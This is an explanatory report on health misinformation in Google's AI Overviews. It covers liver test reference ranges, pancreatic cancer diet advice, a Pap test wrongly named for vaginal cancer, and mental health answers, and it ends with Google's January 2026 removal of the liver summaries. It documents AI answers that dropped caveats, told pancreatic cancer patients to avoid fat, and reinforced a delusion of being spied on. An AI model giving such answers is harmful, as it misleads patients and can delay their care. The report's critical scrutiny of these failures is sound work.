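| ALP (alkaline phosphatase) | An enzyme from the bile ducts that rises when bile cannot drain | Growing or broken bones, pregnancy |
| GGT (gamma-glutamyltransferase) | An enzyme that helps show whether a raised ALP comes from liver or bone | Obesity, alcohol, some drugs |
| Bilirubin | A breakdown product of old red blood cells, which the liver clears | Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition |
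| Albumin | A blood protein that only the liver makes | Low in severe infection and some kidney and bowel diseases |

People often call these "liver function tests", but Newsome and colleagues avoid the name because the usual abnormality is a raised enzyme. Enzyme levels roughly indicate current liver injury, while albumin and bilirubin better indicate whether the liver is still working. Neither group directly measures scarring, which eventually makes most chronic liver disease dangerous.

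### How a laboratory decides what is normal

The textbook method for setting a normal range is to test a group of healthy people and take the middle 95% of their results. This leaves 2.5% of the group above the upper limit and 2.5% below the lower limit, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside the range on any single test.

The normal range depends heavily on who counts as healthy. In *Liver Logic*, a lecture for primary care doctors, VanWagner (2026) described laboratories defining normal from 10,000 consecutive patients. Average ALT rose by 40–60% between 1970 and 2000, so a limit drawn from ordinary patients would have risen too. Newsome and colleagues suspect that current ALT limits are too high because the supposedly healthy groups used to set them probably included people with undiagnosed fatty liver disease.

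In *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests*, Åberg, Jula and colleagues (2025) started with 5,412 Finnish adults and excluded anyone who had signs of liver disease, developed it in the next ten years, was overweight, drank hazardously, had diabetes or took drugs that can harm the liver. That left 396 people. The upper limit for ALT fell from 84 to 57 units per litre (U/L) in men and from 50 to 35 in women, while the typical result barely changed.

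Even then, the limit depended on statistical choices. ALT results cluster at the low end with a long tail of high values, and only 137 of the men in the final group had an ALT result, so about three of them determined where the top 2.5% began. For the same men, a method that corrects for the long tail gave a limit of 47 instead of 57. Cutting off the top 5% instead of the top 2.5%, as some earlier studies had done, gave 41.

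Specialists disagree about which kind of ALT limit doctors should use. The American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* puts the healthy upper limit at 29 to 33 for men and 19 to 25 for women, and advises doctors to assess anyone above it. Åberg and colleagues argue for higher limits, because a slightly raised ALT added little to a person's absolute risk and a lower limit would lead to many more healthy people being tested. Google's summary could not have given one ALT limit that all these specialists would accept.

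### A woman with an ALT of 45

If a woman in Britain has an ALT of 45, her result would look normal against the range of 7 to 55 in Mayo Clinic's *Liver function tests* (2025), an American hospital's page for patients. But Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust's *Biochemistry Adult Reference Ranges* (2025), from an NHS laboratory in Kent, gives an upper limit of 50 for men and 35 for women, so that laboratory would class her result as high.

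Mayo Clinic's page says below the list that the figures are typical for adult men and might be "slightly different" for women and children. If Gemini copied the numbers and left out that sentence, its answer would have the fault the charity described. "Slightly" also understates the difference in Kent, where one limit falls by nearly a third.

Whether her result counts as normal depends on the list. The table adds two lists from Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals: *Routine Chemistry Reference Ranges* (2024) and *Chemistry Reference Intervals* (Ball and Bumstead, 2025). It also includes *What Liver Tests Measure*, a chart from the Cleveland Clinic, another large American hospital.

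| Source | Upper ALT limit, men (U/L) | Upper ALT limit, women (U/L) | A woman's result of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 55 | Not listed | Normal by the men's range |
| Synnovis, April 2024 | 55 | 55 | Normal |
| Ball and Bumstead, December 2025 | 45 | 34 | High |
| Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust | 50 | 35 | High |
| Åberg and colleagues | 57 | 35 | High |
| *What Liver Tests Measure* | 40 | 19 | More than twice the limit |
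| *ACG Clinical Guideline* | 29–33 | 19–25 | About twice the limit |

The two Synnovis lists show that a single limit for both sexes has been used in Britain as well as America. The woman's result would have been normal on the 2024 list and high on the 2025 list, with no change in her liver. *Liver blood tests and abnormal values*, a set of typical cut-offs for research on English GP records, also has one ALT limit, 50, for everyone. The charity's objection therefore also applies to British laboratories, which were giving some women the same false reassurance as Google's summary.

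The difference could affect whether she has further tests. Newsome and colleagues advise doctors to consider investigating any result outside the laboratory's range, even one only slightly above it. She might therefore have an ultrasound scan and blood tests for hepatitis B and C, autoimmune disease and iron overload. If she believed the Mayo Clinic range applied to her, she might see no point in having them.

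She would probably be fine either way. Åberg and colleagues also followed about 20,000 adults from three Finnish health surveys. About 6% had an ALT between one and one and a half times the limit for their sex. Within ten years, 1.4% of that group had a serious liver event, such as a diagnosis of cirrhosis or liver cancer, compared with 0.3% of people with an ALT in range. The risk is small, but some of the causes are treatable, and an early diagnosis is more useful than a late one.

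### Age, ethnicity and laboratory equipment

Age makes the biggest difference for ALP, because growing bones release it. Synnovis gives a range of 60 to 425 U/L for children over four weeks old and 30 to 130 for adults. An ALP of 300 is therefore normal for a 12-year-old but more than double the upper limit for an adult. The lower limit for albumin falls from 35 grams per litre in younger adults to 32 between the ages of 60 and 90, so a result of 33 is low at 50 but normal at 70.

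The evidence on ethnicity is less clear. In *Determining Upper Limit of Alanine Aminotransferase in Iranian Cohort Population*, Ahmadi, Naleini and colleagues (2025) say that the normal range for ALT varies with race and ethnicity, so they calculated a limit for Iranians. But Åberg and colleagues cite an international study that found meaningful regional differences only for GGT. Some apparent differences between populations also have other explanations. For example, a low limit from South Korea came from liver donors with an average age of 29. The charity was right that the summary ignored ethnicity, but there is no standard set of ethnic ranges that Google could have used instead.

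Laboratories' equipment and methods affect the numbers too. The influential study that proposed ALT limits of 30 for men and 19 for women used a test without pyridoxal phosphate, a form of vitamin B6 that the enzyme needs to work fully. Åberg and colleagues give this as one reason the study's limits were so low. The Kent laboratory takes its ranges for ALT, AST and GGT from Roche, which makes its test kits, so a hospital with another supplier may well use different ranges. According to *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off for Predicting Liver Outcomes*, laboratories' upper limits for ALT run from 35 to 79 in men and 31 to 55 in women.

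The Independent reported that the Guardian also faulted the summary for ignoring patients' nationality. Nationality itself doesn't affect the liver, but the country where a patient is tested can matter because laboratories in different countries use different units.

### Where the factor of 10 comes from

The British Liver Trust does not explain how it arrived at a factor of 10, but the most likely source is a difference in units. British laboratories report albumin in grams per litre, and American ones usually report it in grams per decilitre, which is a tenth of a litre. Pathology Harmony Group's *Clinical Biochemistry Outcomes* (2011), which sets out agreed British ranges, gives 35 to 50 g/L for albumin. Mayo Clinic gives 3.5 to 5.0 g/dL, which is the same range.

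The bilirubin figures differ even more, for the same reason. The agreed British limit is 21 micromoles per litre, and Mayo Clinic's is 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, which converts to about 20.5 micromoles per litre. For ALP, both countries use U/L, and the upper limits are 130 and 129. On three of the six tests, American and British standards are nearly the same once the units match. ALT limits do differ, but the highest limit for women in the table above, 55, is only about three times the lowest, 19.

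The charity's figure is therefore misleading if it suggests that healthy American and British livers give results ten times apart. It could still describe a real danger, since a British patient with a normal bilirubin of 12 might see an upper limit of 1.2 on a screen and conclude that the result was ten times too high.

That mistake would alarm the patient and probably prompt a call to the doctor. A units mistake with albumin could instead hide a problem. An albumin of 25 g/L is low and may be a sign of serious illness, but it looks far too high next to an American range of 3.5 to 5.0, so a patient might look up the causes of high albumin instead of low albumin.

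### Healthy people with abnormal results

A doctor who orders six tests gives a healthy person six chances to fall outside a range. If each range covers 95% of healthy people and the tests are independent, the chance that all six results are in range is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one abnormal result is the remainder:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

So about one healthy person in four would get an abnormal result on a panel like this. That is the top of the plausible range, because liver tests are not independent. ALT and AST tend to rise together, so the same person often has abnormal results on both. If all six tests always moved together, the figure would be only 5%. Doctors also worry mainly about high enzyme levels, and counting only the top 2.5% on each test would lower the estimate to 14%, still assuming independence.

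Abnormal results are common among patients. Newsome and colleagues report that GPs sent a Birmingham hospital trust 130,849 requests for liver blood tests in 2016, and 30% produced at least one result out of range. These patients had some reason to be tested, so a higher proportion would have been ill than in the general population, but many had nothing seriously wrong with their livers.

The charity's other figure is that 20% of people with abnormal results have a completely healthy liver. Newsome and colleagues, whose guideline group included a representative of the British Liver Trust, cite no such figure, but they do report that 20% of all liver blood tests in one Scottish study were abnormal. The charity may have confused the two, though it gives no source that would confirm this or rule it out.

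Their other evidence suggests that the share without serious liver disease is much higher than 20%. In another study from the same part of Scotland, doctors diagnosed significant liver disease within five years in only 3.9% of people with an abnormal result. A study in Birmingham and Lambeth found specific conditions such as viral hepatitis or autoimmune disease in 5%. *Should patients with abnormal liver function tests in primary care be tested* similarly concludes that most people with an abnormal result in British general practice have no previously undetected disease of the kind further tests would look for.

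But people without a diagnosis can still have an unhealthy liver. The 5% figure excludes fatty liver disease and alcohol-related liver disease, which together cause about 90% of deaths from liver disease. Many people without a diagnosis drink heavily or are obese, and some will have early damage that nobody has looked for. The true share with "completely healthy" livers could be 20% or 60%, depending on how much fat or inflammation a healthy liver may contain. The charity's general point, that an abnormal result can worry people unnecessarily, is sound without the number.

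It is still unsafe to ignore an abnormal result. Among patients who arrived at hospital with end-stage liver disease and no earlier diagnosis, more than half already had abnormal liver blood tests on record that nobody had followed up.

### Why normal results can hide cirrhosis

Cirrhosis is severe scarring of the liver, usually after years of damage. A person can have it with normal ALT and AST because those tests detect cells that are dying now, while the scars may come from cells that died long ago. In fatty liver disease and alcohol-related disease, the enzymes may never rise much, and their levels don't show how severe the scarring is. Tests of liver function are little help at this stage because the liver has a lot of spare capacity. Blood clotting, for example, usually becomes abnormal only after the liver has lost more than 70% of its ability to make proteins.

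Newsome and colleagues illustrate the problem with two patients. One takes a statin, has an ALT of 80 and is well. The other has end-stage alcohol-related liver disease and an ALT of 30, and may have weeks to live. Anyone who checked only these results against a list of normal values would worry about the first patient instead of the second.

A normal ALT is common even in people with serious liver disease. Åberg and colleagues cite a review in which 91% of people with cirrhosis but no symptoms had a normal ALT, as did 72–88% of people in primary care with advanced liver scarring. In their own Finnish surveys, 68 of the roughly 100 people who later had a serious liver event had a normal ALT at the start.

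That figure is consistent with the 0.3% risk for people with a normal ALT, because about 18,000 people had a normal ALT and a small fraction of a group that large can account for most of the cases. For an average adult, a normal result is good news mainly because serious liver disease was already unlikely before the test.

A normal result is much less reassuring for someone at high risk. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 heavy drinkers have advanced scarring. If 80% of those 100 have a normal ALT, in line with the review, and so do 90% of the other 900, then 80 of the 890 people with a normal result will have advanced scarring. A normal result therefore lowers the chance of advanced scarring only from 10% to 9%.

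Lower limits would not solve this. *Clinical and histopathological features of chronic hepatitis B* compared ALT with biopsy results in patients with the infection, using the strict limits of 30 for men and 19 for women. Of the 202 patients below those limits, 129 (64%) had substantial inflammation or scarring, compared with 72% of patients above them, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who have a biopsy are more likely than others to have liver damage, so these percentages do not apply to everyone with hepatitis B.

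British guidance reflects this evidence. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the NHS in England, tells doctors not to use routine liver blood tests to rule out cirrhosis. For people at high risk, such as men who have drunk more than 50 units of alcohol a week for several months, it recommends a scan that measures liver stiffness. NICE's *Non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD)* (2016) contains the same instruction about blood tests for fatty liver disease. The British Society of Gastroenterology's *Summary of the NAFLD quality standard recommendations* advises doctors not to wait for an abnormal blood test before considering liver disease.

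Doctors can get more out of the same blood tests by combining them. Newsome and colleagues recommend a score called FIB-4 as a first check for scarring in adults with fatty liver disease. The formula is:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelet count × √ALT)

Platelets are the blood cells that help form clots, and their number tends to fall as scarring advances. A 68-year-old man with an AST of 33, an ALT of 25 and a platelet count of 150, at the bottom of the usual range, would have a score of (68 × 33) ÷ (150 × 5), or about 3.0. Doctors commonly treat a score above 2.67 as a sign of high risk, yet both of his enzymes are well within the Kent laboratory's limits for men. The score is far from perfect, and Åberg and colleagues note that doctors should not use it on people who have neither risk factors nor raised enzymes. But this patient could not tell from a list of separate ranges for each test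 why his doctor was concerned.

### How a list could cost someone an appointment

A blood test may be the only warning of liver disease for someone without symptoms. Pamela Healy, chief executive of the British Liver Trust, feared that people with serious disease "may think they have a normal result" and not bother to attend a follow-up appointment.

This could happen to the woman with an ALT of 45. When her surgery asks her to come back, she might look up the normal range, find that it goes up to 55 and decide that the surgery is being overcautious. British laboratories usually print their own range beside each result and mark results outside it, so she would have to trust Google over her own report. But a patient who is told over the phone that a result is "slightly raised" may have no report to check, and the charity says people often get their results with too little context to understand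 them.

The 68-year-old man instead risks being falsely reassured. His ALT and AST are both normal by the men's ranges from Kent, Mayo Clinic and the 2025 London list, but his doctor wants to see him because of his score. If he looks up his numbers, even an accurate list will make it seem that he has nothing to worry about. He would be more likely to keep the appointment if the summary included a warning that normal results do not rule out serious disease.

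Correcting the numbers would help the woman but not the man. His case is probably more important, because many people with advanced scarring have normal enzymes. It is also harder for Google to catch by checking a summary against its sources, since every figure could match the cited page.

### What a safe short answer would say

A short answer can include the missing warning. Lab Tests Online UK's *Liver Blood Tests*, a page for patients, explains in a single sentence that abnormal results can occur in conditions outside the liver and that people with serious liver disease can have normal ones. An AI Overview might read:

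> Normal ranges for liver blood tests depend on the laboratory and sometimes on your age and sex, so it's best to compare your results with the ranges printed on your own report. An abnormal result does not always mean liver disease, and normal results do not rule it out. It's important to keep any follow-up appointment, and you can ask your GP surgery what the results mean for you.

That text is 65 words long, about the median length that Pew Research Center found for Google's summaries. Apart from the reference to a GP surgery, every sentence applies to men and women in Britain or elsewhere. The most important correction comes first, so readers will see it even if they don't expand the summary.

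An answer without numbers doesn't give people what they asked for. Some will scroll down to a page that has them, and a student revising for an exam will find the answer useless. Google could add an example, such as the Kent laboratory's ALT limits of 50 for men and 35 for women, as long as it named the laboratory and gave the units. But people tend to remember a number better than the conditions attached to it, and a reader with an ALT of 34 might see that it is below both limits and read no further. Leaving the numbers out is probably safer, because people often ask this question with their own results in front of them.

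## The answers on pancreatic cancer, vaginal cancer and mental health

The list of liver values misled people mainly by leaving out information. Pancreatic Cancer UK had a stronger complaint about an AI Overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. In its entry in the Patient Information Forum's 2025 report, the charity called this "the exact opposite" of the recommendations. It said many patients need high-fat foods, including every food on Google's list, to gain or maintain weight.

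The charity's own guidance is consistent with that. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2026) tells patients there are no foods they should avoid because of the disease. It advises those who have lost weight to choose full-fat milk, yoghurt and butter, and to avoid low-fat and "diet" products. *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from the English hospice Dorothy House, answers "NO" to whether patients should follow a low-fat diet, and its suggested snacks include cake, crisps, and cheese and crackers.

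### Why patients need the fat

The pancreas makes enzymes that break down fat, protein and carbohydrate in the small intestine. A tumour can block the duct that carries them there, and surgery can remove much of the tissue that makes them. Without enough of these enzymes, food passes through the body partly undigested, a condition called pancreatic exocrine insufficiency. De la Iglesia, Vujasinovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Pancreatic exocrine insufficiency* that about three in four people with advanced pancreatic cancer have it, but caution that many studies of its prevalence use tests that tend to overestimate it.

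Undigested fat makes stools pale, oily and hard to flush, which patients could easily mistake for a sign that they are eating too much fat. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *Diet and pancreatic cancer* (2025) tells them not to cut down, because the cause is a lack of enzymes. Most of them need to take replacement enzymes, in capsules, with every meal or snack.

The booklet suggests starting with at least 50,000 or 75,000 units for a main meal and taking more with fatty food. A healthy pancreas makes about 720,000 units for a small meal, so the starting dose replaces 7–10% of normal output. That can be enough because the pancreas normally makes far more than the body needs. De la Iglesia and colleagues explain that fatty stools typically appear only when the output of lipase, the enzyme that digests fat, falls below 10% of normal.

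Both the summary and the guidance address a real problem with digesting fat. The summary advised avoiding fat, while the guidance recommends taking enzymes so that the patient can digest it.

Removing the fat also removes a lot of energy, because fat contains about nine calories per gram, compared with four for protein or carbohydrate. Someone who cuts 40 grams of fat a day loses 360 calories and would have to eat another 90 grams of protein or carbohydrate to replace them. That is difficult for a person who feels sick and fills up quickly, both common symptoms of pancreatic cancer. These figures apply only if the body absorbs the fat, so a high-fat diet without enough enzymes would help much less.

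More than 80% of people with the most common type of pancreatic cancer are malnourished at diagnosis, according to the *Report from the 21st Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*. The review article *Advanced Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* lists weight loss, muscle loss and a reduced ability to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery as possible consequences of the enzyme shortage. The main concern Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK raised with the Guardian was that someone who followed Google's advice might be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or "potentially life-saving surgery", Health Tech World reported.

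A low-fat diet could also hide the enzyme shortage, because people who eat less fat may have no obvious symptoms. A patient who followed the summary might see their stools return to normal, think the advice had worked, and have less reason to mention the problem to a doctor who could prescribe enzymes. Doctors already miss many such patients. In a large American study that de la Iglesia and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of people with pancreatic cancer filled a prescription for enzymes, and 5.5% received an adequate dose.

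The advice's possible effect on survival is less clear. Health Tech World reported that specialists thought it could increase the risk of dying. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Cohort studies suggest that enzyme treatment helps patients keep weight on and tolerate chemotherapy, and might help them live longer, but de la Iglesia and colleagues note the lack of randomised trials. All four researchers reported fees from Abbott and Viatris, which sell pancreatic enzymes. *Expert opinion on management of pancreatic exocrine insufficiency in pancreatic cancer* also describes the clinical data as limited, but still calls the treatment essential.

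### When eating less fat makes sense

EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* took a milder view of the summary, saying its advice "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context". That view has some merit. De la Iglesia and colleagues call fat restriction "generally unnecessary" for patients who take enough enzymes, but many patients don't. Someone with bad diarrhoea who is waiting for an enzyme prescription may well feel better after a few days of plainer food.

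American organisations are more willing than British ones to recommend this. *Diet and Nutrition*, a booklet from the American pancreatic cancer charity PanCAN, lists fatty, greasy and fried foods among those that may worsen diarrhoea, and recommends lean meat and low-fat or fat-free dairy products. But it also recommends avocados, olives and nuts for their calories, and has a chapter on enzymes.

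Other American pages give blunter advice. UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists "high-fat meats and cheeses" among foods to avoid. Yaceczko, one of the two dietitians who supplied the list, also co-wrote the first American consensus on enzyme treatment for pancreatic cancer. *Pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy in pancreatic cancer* (Gallagher, Yaceczko and colleagues, 2026) advises doctors to prescribe more lipase for fattier meals. The two positions are compatible if patients avoid greasy food that makes them ill and take enough enzymes with everything else. A reader who saw only the list would miss the advice about enzymes.

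Not all American sources agree with the list either. *Diet and Nutrition*, on the patient website Let's Win, calls it a myth that patients who take enzymes should avoid fats.

Jewell's verdict of "completely incorrect" is therefore too strong if applied to every kind of fatty food and every patient. But the advice was wrong and potentially dangerous as an instruction to everyone with the disease. The detail about types of fat that Google mentioned in its defence would have helped most if it included advice for people losing weight to eat more of some types.

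### Where the advice could have come from

Google said the summary cited Johns Hopkins University, among other sources. The outlets do not identify the page, but the university's hospital publishes one that may be relevant. Walsh's *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition* recommends olive oil, nuts, fatty fish, and low-fat milk, yoghurt and cheese. It warns that "unhealthy fried, greasy and fatty foods may cause digestive issues", and tells patients to seek help early if they are losing weight. Gemini could have produced "avoid high-fat foods" just by shortening this advice.

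Gemini's answer would have needed even less change from a page by the American charity Blood Cancer United, which tells people with pancreatic cancer to "avoid fried, greasy and fatty foods". The whole answer could have been drawn from these pages.

Another hypothesis is that Gemini mixed up advice for different groups of people. The most likely source of confusion is pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for chronic pancreatitis 2021* recommends limiting fat to 30–35 grams a day in the short term for some patients in pain. For patients whose pancreas no longer makes enough enzymes, it recommends 40–70 grams a day with enzyme treatment, because too little fat makes malnutrition worse. A newer review, *Nutritional Management in Chronic Pancreatitis*, reports that experts no longer recommend strict long-term fat restriction for everyone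 with the condition.

Broader articles often lack these distinctions. *Pancreas*, a general review of the organ and its disorders, recommends a low-fat diet in a passage on treating and preventing pancreatic diseases. Advice for healthy people could cause the same confusion. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Healthier Diet May Reduce Your Risk for Pancreatic Cancer* recommends limiting saturated fat, which is reasonable for someone trying to stay well, but its title contains most of the words a newly diagnosed patient would type.

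There is no public evidence that Gemini retrieved any of these pages. The American cancer pages are the simpler explanation, since they contain similar advice for the right patients.

### A Pap test for the wrong cancer

The Eve Appeal searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" and got a summary that listed a Pap test. In its guide to AI summaries, it tells readers that a Pap test "is not a test for vaginal cancer".

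A Pap test is a form of cervical screening, which aims to prevent cervical cancer. A nurse or doctor brushes cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, and a laboratory checks them for changes that could turn into cancer if untreated. Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* describes it as an older method that Britain used before 2019 and America still uses. British laboratories now test the sample first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers, and examine the cells only if they find it. The summary therefore named a test for the wrong part of the body, and used a term that is out of date for British readers.

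Screening is also meant for people who feel well, but someone searching for symptoms and tests may already have a symptom. Vaginal cancer can cause bleeding after sex or after the menopause, unusual discharge, or a lump. To diagnose it, a doctor examines the vagina, often with a magnifying instrument called a colposcope, and takes a small tissue sample. A pathologist then checks the tissue for cancer under a microscope. Scans can show whether it has spread.

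A clear cervical screening result does little to rule out vaginal cancer. It means that the laboratory found no high-risk HPV, or no worrying cell changes, in a sample from the cervix, which may have been taken several years ago. The test does not sample the vaginal wall. A clear result does not completely rule out cervical cancer either.

The Pap test has a minor role in finding vaginal cancer. The sample sometimes contains abnormal cells from the vagina, and the person taking it may notice something unusual. An abnormal result can also lead to a colposcopy, which lets the doctor see the vagina as well as the cervix. *The Vagina Dialogues* (2023), from the British gynaecological cancer charity Lady Garden Foundation, goes further, stating that regular smears can find and prevent vaginal cancer because HPV causes nearly all cases.

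Google could have found some support for its answer on a British charity's website, because a Pap test occasionally finds vaginal cancer by chance. The test is still unsuitable for someone with symptoms, so Athena Lamnisos, the Eve Appeal's chief executive, was right to call the answer wrong for the person most likely to need it.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has some bleeding ten years after her menopause, and her last cervical screening, two years ago, was clear. If she reads that the test checks for vaginal cancer, she too may be falsely reassured and decide that she can wait. Vaginal cancer is rare and probably isn't the cause of her bleeding. But womb cancer is a more common cause, and cervical screening doesn't test for that either, so waiting could delay a diagnosis even if she doesn't have vaginal cancer.

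She might instead ask her surgery for a smear test. That would be less dangerous, because the staff would probably ask why she wanted one and arrange for a doctor to see her.

### "I'm being spied on"

Mind criticised the answers to several searches. One of the websites it objected to in the answers on hearing voices and psychosis was Voice Collective, which serves only young people. The link beside that recommendation went instead to Childline, which is also for young people.

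A person having a psychotic episode may type a delusion into Google. One of Mind's examples was "I'm being spied on". According to Mind's entry in the Patient Information Forum's report, the resulting summaries could encourage the delusion by focusing on how to identify the spy and on the need to take the matter seriously.

Such a summary might advise someone to check for unfamiliar devices on their Wi-Fi or a phone battery that drains quickly. Most people who look will find something like this, and to a person with a delusion it can seem like proof. Mental health professionals generally try not to confirm the belief or argue about it. They acknowledge that the person is frightened and encourage them to get help.

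The same advice could be right for someone else. Abusive partners do put tracking software on phones, and their victims need to know how to find it safely. Nobody outside Google knows how many people who type these words are being watched and how many are unwell. A summary that treated every such search as a sign of mental illness would insult the people in real danger and might put them off seeking protection.

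A doctor could ask a question to find out more, but an AI Overview has only four words to go on. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a report by an American non-profit that advises families on technology, notes that AI Overviews generate a fresh response to each search, while AI Mode carries context through a conversation. If someone searched for hidden microphones, then for neighbours who can hear thoughts, and then typed "I'm being spied on", a system that looked only at the last search would miss the pattern.

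Google could write an answer for both groups that explains how to get help with stalking or a compromised phone, and adds that feeling watched can also be a symptom of severe stress or illness that a GP can help with. It could also show no summary, as it tries to do for highly sensitive topics, but this search is harder to recognise as sensitive because it contains no medical word.

### A week of mania and a 500-calorie meal

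Another of Mind's examples was the summary for "manic episode", which stated that mania lasts for a week, omitting the words "at least". Mania is a period of abnormally high energy or mood, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. Symptoms must usually last at least a week for a diagnosis, and untreated episodes often go on for much longer.

Mind feared that the error would lead people to avoid seeking help. For example, a man whose wife has barely slept for five days and is spending their savings might read that the episode will be over by the weekend. Even with the correct number, he might think that he should wait until the week is up, although the one-week rule isn't meant for deciding when to call for help. Doctors use it to diagnose mania, and they can make the diagnosis sooner if someone needs hospital care.

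In the third example, Mind said AI Overviews "regularly" promoted harmful low-calorie diets to people with eating disorders. The charity supplied a summary that recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days, and blamed the problem on the large amount of poor nutrition advice online. The recommendation resembles popular fasting diets, which limit people to around 500 or 600 calories on certain days, so Gemini would easily have found pages to support it.

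Mind added that anything below 1,200 calories a day counts as starvation. This is too strict as a general definition, since the NHS puts some people with type 2 diabetes on diets of under 1,000 calories. But it selects patients who are likely to benefit and monitors them medically. Treatment for an eating disorder usually aims for regular meals, and long gaps without food can set off binge eating or reinforce the urge to restrict. A fasting plan could therefore cause a relapse in someone who has had an eating disorder, even if other readers would find it merely unpleasant.

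The report does not include the search that produced the 500-calorie answer. If the person mentioned an eating disorder, Google had a clear warning and should not have suggested fasting. If they typed only "quick weight loss meal plan", Google could not have known about an eating disorder, though people with eating disorders are likely to make many such searches.

### Mind's second test

Mind's staff tried again around the time that the charity announced a year-long commission on AI and mental health in February 2026. Rosie Weatherley, its information content manager, asked her team to spend 20 minutes on searches that people with mental health problems tend to make. Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* reports that within two minutes four people, Weatherley included, had each found a false answer:

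- starvation was healthy
- chemical imbalances in the brain cause mental health problems
- an imagined stalker was real
- 60% of benefit claims for mental health conditions are malingering

Two of these closely match the charity's complaints from 2025, which suggests the problems had persisted. The claim about chemical imbalances is a different sort of error, because doctors and drug companies gave patients that explanation for years and many respectable pages still contain some version of it. Researchers now consider it far too simple.

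The test was quick and informal, and the team knew which searches were likely to produce bad answers. Weatherley's account, as the Patient Information Forum quotes it, omits the exact wording and the full summaries, so a reader can't tell whether "the stalker was real" was Google's statement or the team's interpretation of advice on personal safety. But specialists could find bad answers almost immediately, so these failures were probably not extremely rare.

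Mind's chief executive, Sarah Hughes, said the wrong guidance could keep people from treatment and "in the worst cases, put lives at risk". Stephen Buckley, the charity's head of information, had said in January that some summaries were "incorrect, harmful or could lead people to avoid seeking help", according to Search Engine Journal.

Common Sense Media's test of AI Overviews and AI Mode, published in July 2026, provided some outside support. It included 652 mental health prompts on 13 topics, including psychosis, mania and eating disorders. According to OECD's *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026), the two features failed to detect suicide risks and normalised the symptoms of eating disorders. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and does not separate the results for the two features. The prompts also imitated children, so the results may not apply to adults,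 who were Mind's main concern.

### Which errors a check against the sources would catch

The error about mania should be the easiest to catch. Pages that define a manic episode normally include the words "at least", so anyone who compared such a page with the summary would see that those words were missing. Software could probably make the same comparison.

The same check could fail for the answers on pancreatic and vaginal cancer, because reputable organisations have published similar statements. Someone would have to notice that the advice on fat omitted the enzymes, or know that the Pap test finds vaginal cancer only by chance. This takes medical knowledge and, for British readers, familiarity with British practice.

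Checking sources would help least with "I'm being spied on" and the fasting plan. Either answer could match its sources and still endanger the reader, as an accurate list of liver values could. Better retrieval might even increase the danger by supplying more convincing instructions. Google would have to consider who is likely to make the search and how the answer could harm the most vulnerable of them.

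The chance that someone will correct the mistake in time also varies. A person with pancreatic cancer sees doctors and nurses often, and one of them may ask about food or notice the weight loss. The woman with bleeding may not see anyone, because the answer has given her a reason to stay at home. A person who believes they are being spied on may no longer trust the people who could tell them the summary was wrong.

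## Google's removal of the liver test summaries in January 2026

Google withdrew the liver answer within ten days of the Guardian's investigation. On Sunday 11 January 2026 the newspaper reported that searching "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", or the same question about "liver function tests", no longer produced an AI Overview. According to The Independent, similar searches using the usual abbreviation for liver function test, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced one. Google said it was reviewing those examples.

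A few hours later, the technology site TechCrunch tried several of the same searches and got no AI Overviews. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* relayed this result without listing the searches, so they may or may not have included the LFT ones. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reported that summaries for the reworded searches "initially continued to appear", which suggests that Google soon removed those too.

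Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode, so a patient could get an AI-written answer with one more click. The outlets do not report what answers AI Mode gave. For some of the searches, TechCrunch found the Guardian's article about the removals at the top of the results, where a patient would have seen a warning about lists of normal values, at least while the story was recent.

On Tuesday 13 January, Gizmodo found short excerpts from ordinary search results in place of the AI Overview. These excerpts are not necessarily safer, because one from an American hospital's page could give the same limits as the AI Overview and leave out the same warnings.

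### Blocking a search or correcting the answer

The quickest way to deal with a bad summary is to block it for one exact search. Google has not explained how it does this, but the simplest method would be a list of phrases that never get a summary. A block on "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" would not affect "lft reference range", which shares only the word "range" with it.

Google has many phrases to block. People might search for "liver blood tests", "liver function tests", "LFTs" or "liver panel", or name one of the six tests. They might ask for the normal range, reference range, normal values or normal levels, and they might type the phrase alone, put "what is" in front of it or add "UK" at the end. Those choices give 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 searches, not counting misspellings.

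Google could instead withhold summaries for a whole class of searches, such as all those its systems identify as being about normal liver values. It already aims to show no AI Overviews for hard news. Deciding how wide to make the class is difficult. A narrow block might miss a patient who types "ALT 45 female". A block on everything about liver tests would catch her search, but it would also remove a harmless answer about whether to eat before giving blood. Agnoli and colleagues favour a wide block. They urge Google to turn AI Overviews off, or simply refer people to a doctor, when a health question is too complex or risky.

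Correcting a summary would help more people than removing it, since they would still get an answer. But Google can't fix an AI Overview with a single edit, as a charity can fix a web page, because Gemini may write a different one next time. Google would have to change which pages Gemini retrieves, change its instructions, or check each new summary for the missing warning.

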